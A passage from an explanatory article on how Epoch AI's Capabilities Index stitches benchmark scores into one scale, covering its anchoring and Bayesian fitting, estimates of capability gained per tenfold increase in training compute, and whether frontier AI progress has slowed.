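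New scores can also change the estimates for old models. Suppose a second run of the hard test in the example raised B's score from 12% to 20%. If both slopes are still 1, the test's difficulty, measured from B, falls from 4 to 3.4. C scored 50% on that test, so the estimate of C's capability falls too, even though C's own scores have not changed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that index values may shift slightly for this reason.

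### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 also leaves them unchanged. The three models in the example could just as well be at 100, 120 and 140, on tests with slopes of 0.1.

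The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be correct. Ho and colleagues fix them by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. Choosing another benchmark as the anchor made very little difference to the estimated capabilities.

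The ECI, which combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses two models as anchors instead. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and converts every other capability in proportion:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In the paper's figures, the two anchors are 0.84 units apart, which corresponds to 20 points on the index. GPT-4 is 0.21 units, or 5 points, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, so it scores 125. Its score on the live index may differ because that index uses different data.

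Changing the anchors would change all the numbers, but it couldn't create or conceal diminishing returns. If the gap between models A and B equals the gap between B and C under one choice of anchors, the two gaps are equal under any other. Whether equal gaps represent equal gains in capability depends on the shape of the curve.

Ratios between scores are meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. That gap is 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5. The scale also has no maximum score.

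Because the scale uses models as anchors, new results for an anchor model can change other models' scores. Suppose new results showed GPT-5 to be weaker than Epoch AI had thought. Its score would stay at 150, so the scores of other models above 130 would rise and those of models below 130 would fall. Someone who looked only at the published scores might think the later models had improved. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

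### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI started fitting the index with a Bayesian model to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to allow direct comparisons between models (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

The least-squares method finds the numbers that fit best but doesn't directly show how far they could be from the truth. To draw error bars, Ho and colleagues moved each model's capability away from its best estimate until the total error of the fit had risen by 5%. A long bar means that a wide range of capability values would fit the scores nearly as well as the best estimate. But the 5% threshold is arbitrary, and the probability that the true capability falls inside the bar is unknown.

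A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a range of values that seem possible before seeing the data, and uses the data to work out which of them are plausible. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI uses wide priors that favour no particular value. Slopes must be positive, which rules out a benchmark on which more capable models do worse. The fit also estimates how much slopes vary between benchmarks, so a benchmark with only a few scores gets a slope closer to the typical one.

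The computer then draws at least 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that are more plausible given the data come up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws, and if the assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability lies within it.

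Each draw includes all the models, so an analyst can count how often one is ahead of another. If GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in 2,400 of 4,000 draws, the estimated chance that it was the more capable model would be 60%. An analyst can't calculate this chance from separate error bars, because they don't show whether the errors in the two estimates tend to go in the same direction. If the fit overestimates how hard some tests are, two models that have both taken those tests may both look too capable, but this error largely cancels out when an analyst compares them.

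The new version also treats errors differently. Under least squares, a score three points away from the prediction counts equally whether the prediction was 50% or 98%. The Bayesian model describes scores with a beta distribution, which covers only the range between 0 and 1, and estimates a separate noise level, σ_b, for each benchmark. If the expected score is μ, actual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of

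2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. A three-point miss is therefore well within one standard deviation at 50% but slightly more than one at 98%. A benchmark whose results often depart from the predictions gets a higher noise level, which reduces its influence on the models' scores.

Epoch AI models benchmark scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so it changes those scores to 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting. According to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), this choice affects the results.

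The entry rule has also become stricter. A model used to need results on at least four benchmarks, but it now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI has normalised them. A model with ten scores of 99% would no longer qualify. Those scores would give little idea of how far the model's ability exceeded the difficulty of the tests. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

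Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. But the true distance between the anchors is still uncertain, which affects models far above GPT-5 the most. Fable 5.2, for example, is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the anchors were really 5% closer together on the raw scale and the other models' capabilities stayed the same, that lead would grow to about 46 points, while a model at 140 would rise by only half a point.

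The intervals also can't account for problems that the statistical model leaves out. For instance, contamination of several benchmarks could raise all of a model's scores together and produce a narrow interval around an inflated estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that the index may overestimate models optimised for benchmarks.

Published scores continue to change. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November 11, 2026, Epoch AI listed it at 169. New test results, the switch to the Bayesian model or both could explain the difference. Three points is about a fifth of a year's progress at the recent rate, so a trend line shouldn't mix scores from different releases of the index.

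### Using individual answers

Standard IRT uses the answer to each question, whereas the ECI uses only a model's overall score on each benchmark. This saves much work and lets the index cover many more tests, since many benchmarks have no public record of individual answers. Ho and colleagues say this choice let them track capability over a longer period than earlier applications of IRT to language models did.

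Overall scores discard information. Two models that both score 60% may have solved the same questions or quite different ones, and an analyst who has only the totals can't tell which. Individual answers can also expose faulty questions, as in Land and M.'s audit of seven benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone splits one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters both, its questions get about twice as much weight in the fit without adding any data.

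Krumdick and colleagues gave 109,564 questions from 27 datasets to 65 models, and every model answered every question. They used this complete set of answers to test whether a few answers from a new model could predict how it would do on other tasks. Their method chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. In the simplest form of IRT, the most informative question is one that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. After 16 questions, their more elaborate version predicted scores on 112 tasks that the model hadn't yet seen, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

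That result supports the idea behind stitched indices, since a model's performance on some tasks is highly informative about its performance on others. But the best predictions came from describing each model with several ability scores instead of one. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models because of their cost and extra settings, which makes it weaker evidence about the models that have led the field since late 2024.

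A single number works less well when test-takers have very different strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from an attempt to put people and AI models on the same scale. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but do little better than chance on science questions like GPQA's. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't reproduce both patterns, because one of the two tests has to be harder for everyone at a given score level. The post therefore switches to four abilities. AI models resemble one another more closely than they resemble people, so a single scale is more reasonable when it includes only models.

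### Averages and other indices

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. With an average, readers can easily see where a model's score comes from. But an average of saturated tests is itself saturated, so the publisher eventually has to replace some of the tests.

The table adds two models to the example, with capabilities of 6 and 8. The first average uses the original two tests, with difficulties of 0 and 4. For the second, the publisher has replaced the easy test with one of difficulty 8.

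| Capability | Average on original tests | Average after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Model A) | 26% | 1% |
| 2 (Model B) | 50% | 6% |
| 4 (Model C) | 74% | 26% |
| 6 | 94% | 50% |
| 8 | 99% | 74% |

The original average rises by 24 points at each of the first two steps, but by only 5 at the last. Replacing the easy test leaves room for higher scores, but it also cuts model C's average from 74% to 26%. The model hasn't changed, so the old and new averages aren't comparable. Retesting the older models would give them comparable scores, but A and B would then be hard to tell apart near the bottom of the scale.

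A stitched index can include all three tests. Model C would stay at about 4, and the new test would help measure the models above it. Epoch AI advertises the ECI as "saturation-proof" for this reason, but the claim holds only if harder tests keep being added. If the best models scored 100% on every benchmark in the index, the fit could only place them somewhere above the hardest one. Enough models must also be scored on both the new tests and the existing ones.

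According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build an internal version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few scores connect Anthropic's private tests to the public data, so a model's score on the internal index isn't directly comparable with its ECI.

Ratings based on votes also avoid a fixed ceiling. On LMArena, people vote for the answer they prefer from a pair of models, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings like those used in chess. This requires new votes for every model, whereas a stitched index can reuse existing test results. Elo ratings also don't show how difficult different benchmarks are. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its formula only works with scores between 0 and 1.

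Two stitched scales can rank models in nearly the same order but put different distances between them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how quickly AI services were getting cheaper at a given level of quality. Leaving out benchmarks with suspected contamination barely affected the ranking of models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it changed the spacing enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. Estimates of returns to compute also depend on the distances between models, so they can change even when the ranking barely does.

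## How much capability does ten times more training compute buy?

A stitched index is calculated without training compute data, so an analyst can plot capability against compute for models whose compute is public and measure the slope. Ho and colleagues did this for three families of Meta's Llama models and found that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97).

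### The slope within a model family

Ho and colleagues fit the logarithmic law, C = k log F + b, with a natural logarithm, so k is the gain from multiplying compute by e. A tenfold increase adds 2.303 times k, because ln 10 is 2.303. The last column of the table gives the gains in ECI points, at 20 points for every 0.84 units.

| Family | k | Units per tenfold increase | Approximate ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
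| LLaMA (February 2023) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 10 |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 7 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 9 |

Nine points would raise a model's expected score from 50% to 87% on ARC-AGI, or from 50% to 67% on WeirdML.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. The recipe determines b, so differences in capability within a family should come mostly from compute. If we fit a line through models from different years, we would also attribute some of the gains from better methods to compute.

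Ho and colleagues also estimated k using every model with a compute estimate and got 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24. That is 0.51 units per tenfold increase in training compute, about 30% more than the family average. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but they expect it to be too high.

Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. A distilled model benefits from the larger model's compute, but the usual estimate counts only its own, so it looks unusually capable for its compute. Because distilled models are mostly small, including them makes the slope too shallow. Developers often don't say whether they used distillation, so this filter is imperfect. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back, they had enough data to add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which had a k of 0.15. The average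 k barely changed, to 0.1625.

The main weakness of the 0.168 average is its sample, which is three families of four models each, all from one company. The newest family, Llama 3.1, has a much lower slope than the other two. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

### The same families on the ECI

The ECI provides a second measurement, with more benchmarks and newer data. Epoch AI published values for all the Llama sizes in September 2026, two months before it switched to the Bayesian version of the index. Meta's papers give each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and training tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

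| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 | 4.0 × 10²² | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 | 7.8 × 10²² | 99.9 | 90.0–106.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.4 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 106.9 | 98.4–111.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²² | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 105.6 | 97.5–110.8 |
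| Llama 2 34B | 2.0 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 104.6 | 96.0–110.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. From the smallest LLaMA to the largest, capability rises by 13.7 points while compute rises by 1.13 orders of magnitude, or 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. The same calculation gives 15 points for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1.

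These slopes are higher than the converted Rosetta Stone figures of 10, 11 and 7, but in both sets Llama 3.1 is well below the others. The two measurements aren't independent, since both use Epoch AI's benchmark data and similar formulas.

Using only the end points exaggerates the contrast between the families. Llama 2 34B scores a point lower than the 13B model, despite being trained with 2.6 times the compute. A least-squares line through all four Llama 2 models has a slope of about 13 instead of 15, while the other two families stay at 12 and 8.

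The intervals are wide compared with the differences between families. If the errors for each family's smallest and largest models were independent, the 90% range for the slope would be about 3 to 22 points for LLaMA, 5 to 25 for Llama 2 and 3 to 13 for Llama 3.1. Errors that the two models share would partly cancel, so the true ranges may be narrower. But they would have to be much narrower to show that Llama 3.1 gained less from compute than Llama 2.

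Most of the uncertainty comes from the small models. The interval for Llama 3.1 8B is 17 points wide, compared with 6 for the 405B model. Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models and tests small ones less consistently.

### Does the slope fall with scale?

The Llama 3.1 family starts at about the compute where Llama 2 ends, so its lower slope could mean that each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability at larger scales. The gains within the family fit that explanation. From 8B to 70B, capability rises by 10.1 points over 0.94 orders of magnitude of compute, or about 11 points per tenfold increase. From 70B to 405B, it rises by only 3.5 points over 0.78 orders of magnitude, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase.

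The evidence for that bend depends heavily on the 70B model's score of 125.5. A straight line from the 8B model to the 405B model passes through 122.8 at the 70B model's compute, and that value is well inside the 70B model's interval. If the 70B model's true score were 122.8, both steps would have the same rate.

The estimate depends on which version of the 70B model is used. Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, scores 122.6, and Llama 3.3 70B, from December, scores 127.4. Meta trained all three versions on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute should be about the same. Yet the gap between the oldest and the newest is 4.9 points, larger than the 3.5 points between Llama 3.1 70B and a model with six times its compute. Some of the 4.9-point gap may be measurement error, and some is probably due to changes in the later stages of training.

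Meta's methods could also have flattened the slope. According to its Llama 3 paper, Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller models after their main training run. This has a similar effect to distillation, though Ho and colleagues knew of no sign that Meta had distilled the small models. For Llama 3.1 to match the first LLaMA's slope of 12, the 8B model would have to score about 108, seven points below its estimate. Seven points would be a lot of help from a larger model, but 108 is still within the 8B model's interval.

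The 8B model's training has the opposite effect, making the family's slope steeper. Meta trained it on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for the 405B model, because small models are cheap to run. A somewhat larger model trained on less text would have performed better with the same compute, so the 8B model is weaker than it could have been for its compute. The first two families have the same bias to a lesser degree, so it can't explain why Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope.

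Larger collections of sizes give more evidence of a bend. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder programming models in six sizes:

| Step | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | 15.1 | 32 |
| 1.5B to 3B | 4.9 | 16 |
| 3B to 7B | 5.5 | 15 |
| 7B to 14B | 3.3 | 11 |
| 14B to 32B | 3.1 | 9 |

If all six models were trained on the same amount of text, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the return falls at every step. The first row is weak evidence because the 0.5B model's interval runs from 63 to 99, but the rate still falls by almost half over the other four. The rate also falls in the first LLaMA family, from about 14 to 13 to 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. But Llama 2's rates are 27, −2 and 28, so the rate for any single step is weak evidence.

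The standard formula for test loss predicts some decline when only model size grows. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give it as

L ≈ E + A/s^α + B/t^β

where s is the number of parameters, t is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If every model in a family sees the same text, only the term A/s^α changes. Researchers at DeepMind estimated α at about 0.34 in 2022, which means that ten times more parameters shrink this term by 54%. The next tenfold increase has only 46% as much left to work on, so it lowers the loss by less than half as much. For the Llama 3.1 models, the formula predicts that the second step will lower the loss about half as quickly per order of magnitude as the first. On the ECI, the rate fell by somewhat more than half.

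The bend would then be real, but partly a result of holding the text constant. When developers increase text along with model size, the same constants imply that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 30% less than the one before, so returns would diminish much more slowly. The formula also describes loss, and capability need not rise in proportion as loss falls.

Ho and colleagues didn't test whether k changes with scale, because there was public data on too few frontier models with very different amounts of compute. The Llama and Qwen figures weakly suggest that returns shrink within families that hold their training text constant. They are too noisy to show how quickly, or whether returns would shrink at all for a developer who also found more text.

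### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

The Llama models were never far ahead of the field, so a measurement from the frontier would help. The best candidate is the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). GPT-4.5 was much larger and lacked the reasoning training that OpenAI was by then giving its o-series. On the September 2026 values, capability rose 11.4 points, from 126.2 to 137.6.

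OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding members, wrote on the day of GPT-4.5's release that each 0.5 increase in the version number had taken roughly ten times more pretraining compute (compute for the main training run on large amounts of text). If that is right, the gain was about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the middle of the Llama range. The figure would be 16 if compute actually rose fivefold and 9 if it rose twentyfold.

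GPT-4's starting score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version separately at 121.9, which would make the gain 15.7 points.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI had two years to improve its methods. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had already reached 129.4. If training it took about as much compute as training GPT-4, better methods added about 3 of the 11.4 points, leaving about 8 for the larger training run. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's compute either, and methods may have improved further before GPT-4.5.

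Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that compute contributed even less. They estimate that better methods add 0.3 units a year with compute held constant, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Over two years, that converts to about 14 ECI points, with a range of 5 to 23. The central estimate is larger than the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. With the lowest estimate, about 7 points of that gain would come from the tenfold increase in compute. The central estimate may be too high for these two models because it also covers the period when reasoning models raised the frontier.

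Two other releases show how much methods can matter. GPT-4.1 came out less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5 and matched its score of 137.5 at a small fraction of the price. The low price suggests that GPT-4.1 is a much smaller model, although OpenAI may have used larger models to help train it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 came out five months after the Llama model and scored 133.1, four points higher.

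The 11-point gain from the step to GPT-4.5 is no sign that returns to compute collapsed at the frontier. Returns could still have fallen a lot, because we can't tell whether the gain came mostly from extra compute or mostly from two years of research.

### Other fits of ability to compute

Three recent studies cover many more models than Ho and colleagues did, but none measures points gained per order of magnitude of training compute on a single stitched index.

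The cleanest experiment uses very small models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,612 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different stages of training. The models ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them on 25 mixtures of text. The checkpoints answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, rather than as right or wrong. This can show improvement before the model starts choosing that option.

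They then applied item response theory and found that estimated ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is the constant-returns law in a setting where the training recipe hardly varies. Ability estimates from the easy set of ARC, a test of school science questions, also accurately predicted how scores on its hard set would rise with compute.

The developers of these models trained the larger ones on proportionately more text, so the straight line doesn't contradict the bend in the Qwen and Llama 3.1 families. But even the largest model is far smaller than LLaMA 7B, and the result can't show what happens at a hundred thousand times its compute. The method also failed to find a useful trend on three of the ten benchmarks, where nearly all the questions were about equally difficult.

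Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. At each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. With 10²⁴ FLOP, this attainable score was 42% on GPQA, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

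These attainable scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Constant returns would produce that shape, because scores are a logistic function of capability. Shrinking returns would stretch the upper part of the curve.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve that could bend in this way, but it didn't predict later models any better. They fitted each curve to models from one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it, which should have been 98%. On average, that share was off by 2.2 percentage points for the simple curve, 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

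That is some evidence for constant returns, but the test could miss shrinking returns. The simple curve has an adjustable ceiling, so if returns shrank at high compute, the fit could lower the ceiling instead of showing a bend. Zhang and colleagues find that some tasks quickly reach a stable ceiling for a given model size, which could be a limit of either the tests or the models.

The study also helps show how far newer methods confound the comparison. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the curve from one period matched the next period's results to within about 2 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, later models scored higher than the older curve predicted for the same compute. Pooling models of different ages should therefore distort the slope most in mathematics, at least among the open models in this comparison.

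Cai and colleagues let families differ explicitly. They combined results for 285 models in 170 families on 12 benchmarks, and described each model by several latent skills instead of one capability. A model's skill is its family's general level plus an effect of its size and training text:

θ = α_family + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

Since compute is about 6 × s × t, the simple law k log F + b is the special case where β₁ and β₂ are equal and β₃ is zero. Otherwise, the gain from ten times more compute depends on how a developer divides it between a larger model and more text. For example, a negative β₃ would mean that increasing the model's size helps less when it is trained on more text.

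The fit improved sharply as the number of skills went from one to three, and Cai and colleagues settled on four, which they tie to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill can have its own return to compute, and they conclude that these separate patterns describe scaling better than a single overall law. However, their model has to assume that the slope β is the same in every family, because the 285 models come from 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family. It therefore can't show whether a family such as Llama 3.1 has an unusually low slope.

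### The missing compute figures

Llama 3.1 is still the newest large family in these comparisons, more than two years after its release. Later open models have public parameter and token counts, so their training compute is easy to calculate. But their developers increasingly use large models to train small ones, which would make the slope hard to interpret. Alibaba did this for the smaller Qwen3 models, Google for Gemma 3, and Meta for Llama 4 Maverick.

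The 13 models that set new records on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026 were all closed models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which don't normally publish training compute. Outsiders can estimate it, but comparisons based on those estimates are unreliable. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier. GPT-5 is three points ahead in the September ECI values.

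According to a data insight on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as training, so the total doesn't show how much went into any one model.

Even a published figure for training compute would need to define what it counts. Reasoning models undergo a lot of reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and learn from the results, and developers also use compute to generate training data. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on the same base model as V3 and reported that the additional training cost $294,000, about 5% of what the base model had cost. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, 6.6 points above V3. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, 5% more compute should have added about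 a quarter of a point. The Llama slopes describe the return to more pretraining, so they are of little use for estimating the return to this kind of training.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed in December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmark scores do, and later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. But both companies' charts plot loss against time instead of compute, so they show how quickly pretraining has improved but not how much each tenfold increase in compute contributed.

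All the measured slopes therefore come from open models, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. This tuning doesn't affect the slope if it helps small and large models equally, but it makes the measured return to compute too low if it helps small models more.

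## Has progress slowed on the stitched scale?

Release dates are public even when training compute isn't, so analysts can measure how much the best models improve each year. On the stitched scale, this rate hasn't fallen. It roughly doubled during 2024, and evidence since then suggests it has held steady or risen.

### The yearly rate

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line through the frontier models, those with the highest capability on their release date. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (range 11 to 16). A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

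Fitting a single line to the scores hides a change of pace. Ho and colleagues also fitted a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The extended line fell slightly below the actual scores, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024.

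In September 2026, Epoch AI got its rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others by fitting a separate line to each group. It counted every model up to and including GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, except for seven, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. This rule mislabels a few later models, such as GPT-4.1. But the fit uses only models that set a record, and GPT-4.1 was seven points behind the best model when it came out, so its label doesn't affect the rates.

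Reasoning and non-reasoning models have separate records, so GPT-4.5 counts as a non-reasoning record with 137.6, although o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 two months earlier. The non-reasoning line is based on 10 models and the reasoning line on 13.

Reasoning models also started from a higher level. On the day the first ones came out, their line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the older pace.

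Progress among non-reasoning models may have been speeding up as well. Their best score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3 points a year. It then rose by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or 11 points a year. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, and using the June 2023 version's lower score would raise the first rate from 3 to 6 points a year.

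### The break in 2024

Analysts can also estimate from the data when the pace changed. They fit two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, try many dates for the breakpoint, and keep the date that gives the smallest errors. The table compares two such fits with the split by type of model, all in ECI points a year.

| Analysis | Earlier rate | Later rate | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, November 2025 | 8.4 | 16.4 | Spring 2024 |
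| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | April 8, 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 | 14 | Type of model |

On their own scale, Ho and colleagues found 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast.

Differences in method explain much of the apparent slowdown in the later rate, from 16.4 points a year to 14 as the data become more recent. If two segments must meet, the fit cannot include a sudden jump, so the second segment has to be steeper to cover it. On Epoch AI's September lines, the rise from the non-reasoning line in April 2024 to the reasoning line in December 2025 averages 15 points a year, which is steeper than either line.

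The same constraint may explain why the break comes several months before the first reasoning model. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that replaces a jump in September with a bend tends to put the bend too early.

Epoch AI tested its April 2024 break using data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters both favoured two line segments over one straight line. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, one criterion favoured two segments in 90% of samples and the other in about 80%.

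Resampling also gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later rate, and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore give much stronger support for a faster pace than for any particular date when it began.

That analysis compared two segments only with a single straight line. A smooth acceleration might have fitted just as well, and Epoch AI looked into this in April 2026 by testing eight curves on four measures of capability:

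- the ECI
- the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on models from the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time to the fitting data, until the data ran out.

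On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well, including a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The data to April 2026 are not enough to determine whether the pace increased once or is still increasing.

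WeirdML was the exception because a single straight line predicted it best, with no speedup or slowdown. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

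The comparison was poorly suited to finding a recent slowdown. Of the eight curves, five can show only acceleration, one is a straight line, and two allow a single change of pace. None could show progress speeding up in 2024 and slowing down again in 2026.

Splitting the reasoning period at GPT-5 gives a rough check for slowing. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the record rose by 13.4 points in 329 days. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it rose by 12.5 points in 306 days. Both rates are just under 15 points a year, with no sign of slowing. The comparison uses only three models, but GPT-5 lies almost exactly on the trend line and the other two are within a point of it.

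### How soon would a slowdown show?

Short periods are a poor guide to whether progress has slowed. GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher, which would have looked like a stall. Six weeks later, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro by 2.8 points. To judge whether a new score is unusual, an analyst needs to know how much scores normally scatter around the trend.

Epoch AI's September analysis supplies a 90% prediction band for the next frontier model. It starts with 500 versions of the index, each fitted to a different resample of the data, and draws a new trend line for each. It then combines them:

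F(ECI | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((ECI − a − bt)/s)

The left side is the chance that a frontier model released on date t scores below a given value. In each of the 500 versions, a and b are the intercept and slope of the line, and s is the typical distance of models from it. F_ν is Student's t-distribution, a bell curve whose thick tails allow for the small number of models. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and covers uncertainty in the scores and the trend, as well as the scatter of individual models.

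For June 9, 2026, when Fable 5 came out, the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9, a width equal to about seven months of progress. If the pace had halved that day, to 7 points a year, and every later record had landed exactly on the slower line, no record would have fallen below the published band until mid-December. If progress had stopped altogether at Fable 5's score of 162.5, a new model with that score would not have fallen below the band until mid-September.

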